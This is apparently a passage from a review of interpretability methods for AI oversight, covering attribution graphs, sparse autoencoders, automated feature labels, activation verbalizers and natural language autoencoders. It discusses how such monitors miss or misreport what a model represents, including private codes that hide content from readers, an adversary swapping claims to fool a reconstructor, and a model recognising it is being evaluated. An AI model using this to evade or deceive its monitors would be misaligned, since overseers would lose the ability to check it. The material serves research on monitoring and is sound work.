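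The same method showed that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and altering them changed how the next line ended. The team found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two smaller organisations.

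### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and they built the tool themselves, but they had little reason to underestimate its success.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that the largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. The error was 11.5% for a small 18-layer model. When they ran the small model's replacement without error nodes or recorded attention, its most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably match more often on ordinary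 text.

Sometimes the graph leaves out the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognized the request. An overseer would often meet unusual inputs like this, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write them.

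Because the attention proportions are fixed, the graphs also miss some of what the attention heads compute. Haiku chose option B, 1945, when asked in which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention heads. The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which known names suppress, so it may give a false answer because one of these features stayed off.

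A cross-layer transcoder can also give the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties favored this. In the Dallas example, this would be like replacing the route through Texas with a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

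Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by making the same change in the model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The effects became less similar over more layers, and the mismatch in their size was worse with larger dictionaries. The graphs are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for predicting the result of an arbitrary intervention.

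Even the explanation of the standard example has large gaps. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post by a single author, simplified the graphs for two prompts about capitals. The simplified graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53, where 1 would mean that all the influence on the answer ran through explained features. The average completeness score, which gives partial credit, was 0.83.

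### Dark matter

SAEs also leave some error, and small errors can make a model's predictions much worse. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the unexplained part "dark matter" and studied it in several hundred SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, and predicted the error's size much better, so the error is not just random noise. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

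They then divided the error into the part the formula predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features was fixed. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still matters, because it harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

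If this pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove all the error. But the pattern comes from SAEs of particular designs, and their encoders may cause part of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues reduced this part slightly by searching for a better code for each activation, and more by using SAE outputs from earlier layers. Some of the nonlinear error may also reflect structures that no short sum of directions describes well, such as the circle that represents days of the week.

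Recent work suggests that the usual measure of error can make SAEs look much better than they are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few enormous values dominate the activations. These values, which help attention heads direct unneeded attention to uninformative tokens, concentrate 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers in a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well therefore scores well even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

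Let $w$ be the share of the variance in that direction. If the SAE reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

$$1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w)\,(1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{rest}})$$

where FVE is the fraction of variance explained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1 - w$ is about 1/890. The SAEs there had a total FVE of 99.96% but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active features left 12% to 33% unexplained by this stricter measure.

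As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the dark matter remained. They also used fairly small SAEs, with four features for each number in the activation, and trained them on only 5 million tokens. Larger SAEs would probably leave less unexplained.

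The problem affects some published dictionaries much more than others. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the total error. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two are nearly equal. For Alibaba's Qwen Scope, the ratio is about 99, but it falls to about 1.03 without the 0.8% of activations that are extremely large, which its developers also left out in training.

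### Whether the features form a fixed list

Researchers would need features that belong to the model and not to the SAE to list everything the model represents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

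SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on a 160-million-weight Pythia model, shared 42%. Even after nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features had appeared in no other run. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and increased with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model truly uses.

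One reply is that the features that appear in only some training runs hardly matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Unstable features were active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them as stable features. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

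The unstable features differ individually across runs, but together they cover much the same part of the activation space, just as a field can be mapped using north and east axes or north-east and south-east ones. On this account, the SAEs find the same region that the model uses but divide it up differently. An overseer might then do better to describe the region as a whole than to label each axis.

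Delisle and Tan found the opposite pattern among the features that looked most important, ranked by how much the model's predictions worsened without each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features were missing from another run, compared with 19 to 27 for features picked at random.

The dominant direction explains this as well. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the activation (10, 0). It can use one feature in the direction (1, 0) with strength 10, or two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their second entries cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, so different runs find different ones. If an experimenter removes one feature of the pair, the other's second entry no longer cancels and the model's predictions get worse, so the removed feature looks important even though its direction depends on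 the training run.

A penalty on total strength favours the single feature, which is penalised by 10 instead of 12.5. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training had a similar effect. The correction also helped researchers find more useful features. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, changing five of the top-ranked features never switched the model between "is" and "are" with the original ranking, but did so 37.5% of the time after the correction.

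The accidental features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so they don't contradict the general finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features matter more. But they do affect researchers who start from the top of an importance ranking, as many do. Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred.

Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature stops activating on them. One example is a feature for American cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles. If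 this happened to a feature for deception, an overseer who monitored it could miss the cases that a narrower feature had taken over.

Several groups are trying to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy. This should help with splitting and absorption, but an overseer would still have to choose the level of detail.

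The most awkward results for SAEs come from untrained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features with plausible automatic labels. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in an untrained copy of Pythia-70M as in the trained model.

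A fairly good reply is that a random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations, so an SAE can find features for words and simple patterns that the network never learned to use. The features of trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but the result shows that neither a good reconstruction nor a plausible label proves that a feature is part of what the model learned.

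### Splitting the weights instead

Sharkey and colleagues have a more basic complaint about SAEs, which is that they divide up activations, while the weights are what carries out the computation. Parameter decomposition tries to divide up the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

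Each component has as many entries as the network has weights. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be needed only on some inputs. If the method works, removing a component that converts French to English should affect translation but not arithmetic.

This avoids some of the problems with SAEs. The components have to account for the whole network, so there is less room for dark matter, and each is a piece of the mechanism rather than a trace it leaves. Ameisen and colleagues said in 2025 that such methods had had initial success in small settings. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses simpler pieces to reduce the computation required. But components that add up to the right weights aren't necessarily understandable, and nobody has proved that a large network has only one good decomposition.

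### Automatic labels

Nobody can read through examples for 30 million features, so language models write most of the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard approach. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages in which a GPT-2 XL neuron was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron's activity. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most scored much lower.

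Later work mostly labels features instead of neurons and uses simpler tests. In detection scoring, the grader uses a label to predict which passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, so guessing would get about half of them right. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.8. *Tree SAE* has a model rank examples by the feature's predicted activation.

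Scores also depend on which model writes the labels and which grades them. Delisle and Tan tried both arrangements with a Qwen model and a Mistral model. For the most important features of Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.551 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral graded them, and 0.669 when they swapped roles, where 0.5 is guessing. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, these scores rose to 0.732 and 0.743. Scores rose in six of the eight models they studied and fell in the other two.

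A wrong label can still do well in such a test, because the inactive passages are usually random. Suppose a feature responds only to contracts that contain a threat. The label "legal language" would distinguish these contracts from recipes and football reports, and the grader would see few ordinary contracts that might reveal the mistake. A proper test of the label has to include near misses, such as contracts without threats.

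Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled a feature involved in addition, where they could check it on every possible problem. From examples in ordinary text, they had labelled the feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it was active when the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. Both descriptions fit nearly the same examples, although the first is about the answer and the second is about the input. The researchers expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, which have dozens of subtle variants and can't be checked against every possible case.

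A feature with a high score may not reappear in another SAE either. One SAE trained by Paulo and Belrose had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. The closest match in a second SAE was a feature for short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Labels for unstable features also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as labels for stable ones.

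These scores also don't measure what the model does with a feature. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found 15 features that each responded strongly to a particular name. He tested them on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing one feature reduced the model's preference for the matching name, but with all 15 removed, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The most selective features also tended to have less causal effect.

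The study, by a single independent researcher, covers one small model and one task. Still, it illustrates the limits of a good label, which may show that a feature carries information but not that the model uses it.

### Ambitious, pragmatic and sceptical views

These results have divided researchers over what to aim for. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has set out an ambitious goal. Paulo and Belrose summarize it as the hope of listing all the features in a model, which might let researchers check claims such as "the model will never lie." Checking that claim requires a complete list, because a lie could depend on a missing feature. The dark matter and the unstable features are therefore direct obstacles to using SAEs this way, even if the listed features are good.

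Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a mechanism helps most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. He says this understanding should also carry over to future models better than tricks that happen to work today. He thinks researchers can measure progress, since circuits have become simpler and more faithful. So far, his results support this only for small models.

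Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion. In March 2025 the team reported that classifiers built from SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now start from a specific safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first.

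This makes it harder to spend years on a method that never becomes useful. But nobody can train a probe for a hidden goal that nobody suspects. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for this, since they find features without anyone having to name them first. However, they don't always find the ones an overseer needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations have them.

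Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that language models are complex systems, like brains or economies, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. In their view, a model that takes up terabytes can't be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp without leaving out nearly everything in it. They also say that years of effort have produced little of practical use. They recommend working from the top down, finding and controlling representations spread over many neurons rather than trying to explain every part.

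The argument about size is similar to Suzuki and Wang's and has the same limit, since a description can be useful even if it is too long for a person to read. The complaint about results is harder to answer. The Dallas and rabbit examples show that some behaviour has a mechanism people can follow and test, but Anthropic's team found no satisfying account for three-quarters of the prompts it tried. The disagreement is partly about whether better methods will explain more of them.

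In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the lack of understanding of AI systems essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes this passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This goal is more modest than a complete description, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining the rest of the model.

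As of October 2026, the target year is less than three months away. Anthropic uses interpretability to check models before release. Munigety recounts that Anthropic's activation verbalizers revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being evaluated, even when the model didn't say so. But one success doesn't show that a tool finds most problems, and SAE reconstruction scores don't measure this. To know what share of a model's problems the tools catch, researchers would need a full list of those problems, which they don't have for an ordinary model. They can estimate the share by planting problems themselves, but only for the kinds of problem they think to plant.

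## Language models trained to describe another model's activations

The features from a sparse autoencoder still need labels, and people need training to read an attribution graph. A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations in English. Anyone can read the descriptions, but they are harder to check because nobody has a list of what a given activation contains.

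### Training on questions with known answers

Software can insert an activation from one model into a second model's input in place of a token's list of numbers, and the second model then processes it as if it were a word. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes Patchscopes, a 2024 method that inserts activations in a similar way without any training. A researcher puts the activation into an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", and the model completes it.

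*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the second model works substantially better. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt built LatentQA, a training set for this. Its activations come from conversations in which an opening instruction settles some fact, for example that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. The researchers can therefore answer questions such as "In what ways does the assistant engage the user?", and they train the second model to give the same answers from the activations.

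Karvonen and colleagues call such question-answering models activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it is first trained on a simpler task, reproducing the text that came just before the activation. Any text can supply examples for this. Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoders first turn the activation into a short list of active concepts. The answering model receives only this list, so its answers have to depend on those concepts.

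All these methods have the same limit as the reporter in the vault example, because people can write training answers only for facts they already know. Most of those facts come from the text. An oracle could learn to report a hidden plan only by generalizing from easier questions.

A question can also suggest a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 and asked one why the model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle invented an explanation about how easy a brand name is to remember. Rewording a question could also shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. The researchers' use of a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

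### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need correct answers. They judge a description by whether a second network can rebuild the activation from it. The method works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text, record the activation $h$ at one layer and position, and scale it to length 1. For the main Claude experiments, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.
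2. Give the activation to the verbalizer, a modified copy of the target. It has a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with a placeholder where the activation goes. It writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, another copy of the target that stops at the layer where $h$ came from. A learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at $h$.
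4. Measure the squared distance between the guess and $h$, and train both networks to reduce it.

If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

At first this doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. The team therefore uses a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and lists the four or five things a language model would most need to be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

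In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. If four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the descriptions it receives. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the style of the warm start.

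The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size took more steps than the last.

During the warm start, the verbalizer first learns to describe a model's internals from guesses that another model, Opus, made by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They reduced the risk by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, where Opus would have had more reason to speculate about an assistant's motives.

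### What the reconstruction score measures

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. It does not follow that the text describes 70% of what the model represents, or that the remaining 30% is hidden.

As with sparse autoencoders, a few directions with large variance can dominate the score, so it doesn't measure how many facts were captured. The missing 30% of the variance could be noise or harmless detail, but it could also include a small signal that determines what the model does next.

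The text may not contain the recovered 70% either. If a description mentions a French rental contract, the reconstructor can add whatever activations for such contracts usually have in common, most of which the description doesn't mention. A reader who lacks the reconstructor's knowledge therefore learns less from the same description.

A text this short also cannot get a perfect score. Its 500 tokens can hold at most about 8,500 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 65,000. Activations from real text follow patterns, so they need fewer bits than that, but the descriptions are designed to be summaries.

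### How often the explanations are true

Some claims in these explanations are easy to check because they are about the input text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows an explanation that mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text.

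False claims usually fit the theme of the passage. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for their themes and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting a finding.

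The team also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right theme worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But these were averages over noisy results, so the reconstructor can't reliably identify a particular false claim.

The rate of checkable false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the explanations became more informative on all five of the team's other tests. If reconstruction rewarded true claims over false ones, one would expect training to make the explanations more accurate.

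In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and then added 50 steps in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For instance, it described an announcement for a Korean language programme as an "academic event" with a "likely university setting".

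All of this evidence concerns claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" cannot be checked against the text, and Bazzani and Mossing's reward did not depend on such claims. They could be more or less accurate than claims about the text.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, not whether it is correct. For example, an explanation might be that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second part with "the model is guessing the reader's social class" would give the same score. Only an intervention on the model would distinguish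 the two explanations.

They acknowledge that this is a limiting case. A reconstructor trained on a lot of English text would often shift its guess in response to "social class", usually in the wrong direction. Two studies of released autoencoders suggest that this effect is weak for details in practice.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined 1,517 specific claims in explanations of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Dingeto replaced each claim with a false one and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims, although the explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the explanations.

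The true share is probably higher than 2%, since the test missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain a topic. Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the gist. Many of the details may be missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer has to guess them.

The other study, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), tested whether the reconstructor can tell a true explanation from a false one. In 320 comparisons, it always matched an activation to its own explanation rather than to one from a different conversation. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in each explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor matched the activation to the original explanation rather than the altered one only 60.2% of the time. That result is barely distinguishable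 from guessing, given the sample of 35 and standard error of 6.7 points.

That result may be too pessimistic, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. Some of their claims were probably false already, and the reconstructor would have no basis for preferring one false claim to another. But the test was also easier than a human reader's task, because the reconstructor could compare each explanation with the real activation, which a human reader never sees in a usable form.

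A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders over 500 training steps. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention how the model might have solved a maths problem and less informative about when a book was written.

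### Steering with edited explanations

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see how the edit affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They took the explanation for the line break, $z$, and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" to get $z'$. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation:

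$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for the layer where that model does its planning.

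This shows that the explanation is connected to something that influences the rhyme. But adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word more likely even if the model had no plan. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

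Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that adding the direction works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. A model would respond to that whatever it had believed before. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

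### Private codes

The loss doesn't require the text to have its normal English meaning. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code. For example, the verbalizer might mention a Korean king whenever the target model's activations encode a suspicion that it is being tested. The reconstructor could learn to rebuild those activations from the mention and score very well, while a reader would see only a mistaken reference to Korean history.

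Without the warm start, some of Anthropic's early runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished autoencoders for codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Denamganaï got a similar result by having another model reword the explanations.

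These tests can detect a code that depends on word choice or order. They would miss the Korean king, because a French translation would still mention a Korean king. To detect this kind of code, researchers have to find false statements that the reconstruction depends on, and then check whether a different reconstructor depends on them too.

Dingeto did this with small networks trained on template-generated stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. Standard training produced private codes in all five runs. In the affected parts of the explanations, the reconstruction had depended on 53% to 89% of the statements. With an independent reconstructor, it depended on only 8% to 23%, while true statements kept their influence. If the independent reconstructor had merely been worse, the true statements should have lost influence too.

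It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. The templates left the verbalizer little to describe, and Dingeto attributes the errors in the released Qwen autoencoder mainly to missing information rather than codes. Anthropic's finding that false claims contribute less to reconstruction than true ones also suggests that its autoencoders don't rely heavily on such codes. Swapping in an independent reconstructor would test this more directly.

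### Whether verbalizers reveal more than the input text

A true description may be of little use to an overseer if it only repeats the target model's input, which the overseer normally has already. Li and colleagues tested this objection on six datasets that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. A typical question is what currency is used in a country named in the input. They compared two verbalization methods with a model that received the input text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

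| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Overall, the activations gave the trained verbalizer no advantage over the text alone, though it did better on some datasets. With Llama, for example, it named an athlete's sport correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% without the activations.

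Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. This method did at least as well as the trained verbalizer on four of the six datasets, so a verbalizer could succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to answer from its own knowledge instead of the target's.

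These results show that the datasets can't be used to tell whether a verbalizer found anything beyond the text. They don't show that verbalizers ignore activations, since the verbalizers had nothing else to work from. The second experiment is more worrying for an overseer, because a verbalizer that fills gaps with its own knowledge could attribute that knowledge to a model that lacks it.

Part of this objection applies to natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. The autoencoders' explanations also sometimes quote the input. Bazzani and Mossing measured how well quotation alone works by training a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read the activations at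 those 12 positions. Much of a good score may therefore come from identifying the text.

But autoencoders have also recovered information that isn't in the prompt. In the game Taboo, researchers train a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. The word comes from the extra training, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt could not recover it.

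Bazzani and Mossing looked for a middle case, in which the text contains the information but the model can't report it. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essayist's native language. They tried 32 ways of asking, and in almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either.

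How useful the explanations are depends on how capable the overseer is. An overseer about as capable as the model could learn something from them that it would miss in the text, while a much stronger one might not need them. The warm-start summaries for these autoencoders complicate this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them after reading the texts. The verbalizer may have learned some of its skill at judging authors from Sonnet rather than from Qwen's activations.

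The explanations have been less helpful for predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the explanations showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the results after the first 100 steps. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Perhaps a single activation contains little information about how the model would behave in other circumstances.

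### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy is to change the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. Each has to detect some designated content, such as whether a certain word occurred in the recent text. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

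where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text and $w$ sets how much readability matters. The model therefore learns to store the designated content in a form that a linear probe can read. To make sure that the classifiers hadn't developed a code of their own with the model, Dingeto measured the results with new probes.

On the template networks, the designated content became fully readable with almost no loss in prediction performance. New verbalizers produced correct descriptions of it nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then trained Pythia-160M further with 64 designated words. Probes detected these words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without the extra training (0.5 is guessing). The effect on text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but was no longer negligible with 512.

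The verbalizer improved less than the probes. Its claims that a designated word was present were right about 45% of the time on the RECAP model, compared with 6% on the ordinary model. Dingeto tried larger reconstructors and direct rewards for truth, but neither made the verbalizer match the probes' improvement. It is more useful to have a probe check the verbalizer's claims. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96 on the RECAP model, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model.

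Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in an explanation with the false one that scores best with the reconstructor. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for false words. The probe on the RECAP model still detected the false claims, with a score of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance. An overseer shouldn't use reconstruction to detect false claims if something has a reason to fool it.

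RECAP keeps content readable only if its designers thought to designate it. The probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one for words outside the list. This readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. It applies to what the model stores rather than what it uses, since changing the activation that held the designated content barely affected the model's behaviour.

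The words in the Pythia experiment described facts about the text that an overseer could have checked by reading it. Making a model's intentions readable in the same way would require labels for those intentions, and the question-answering methods don't have these labels either.

### Running costs and what one activation leaves out

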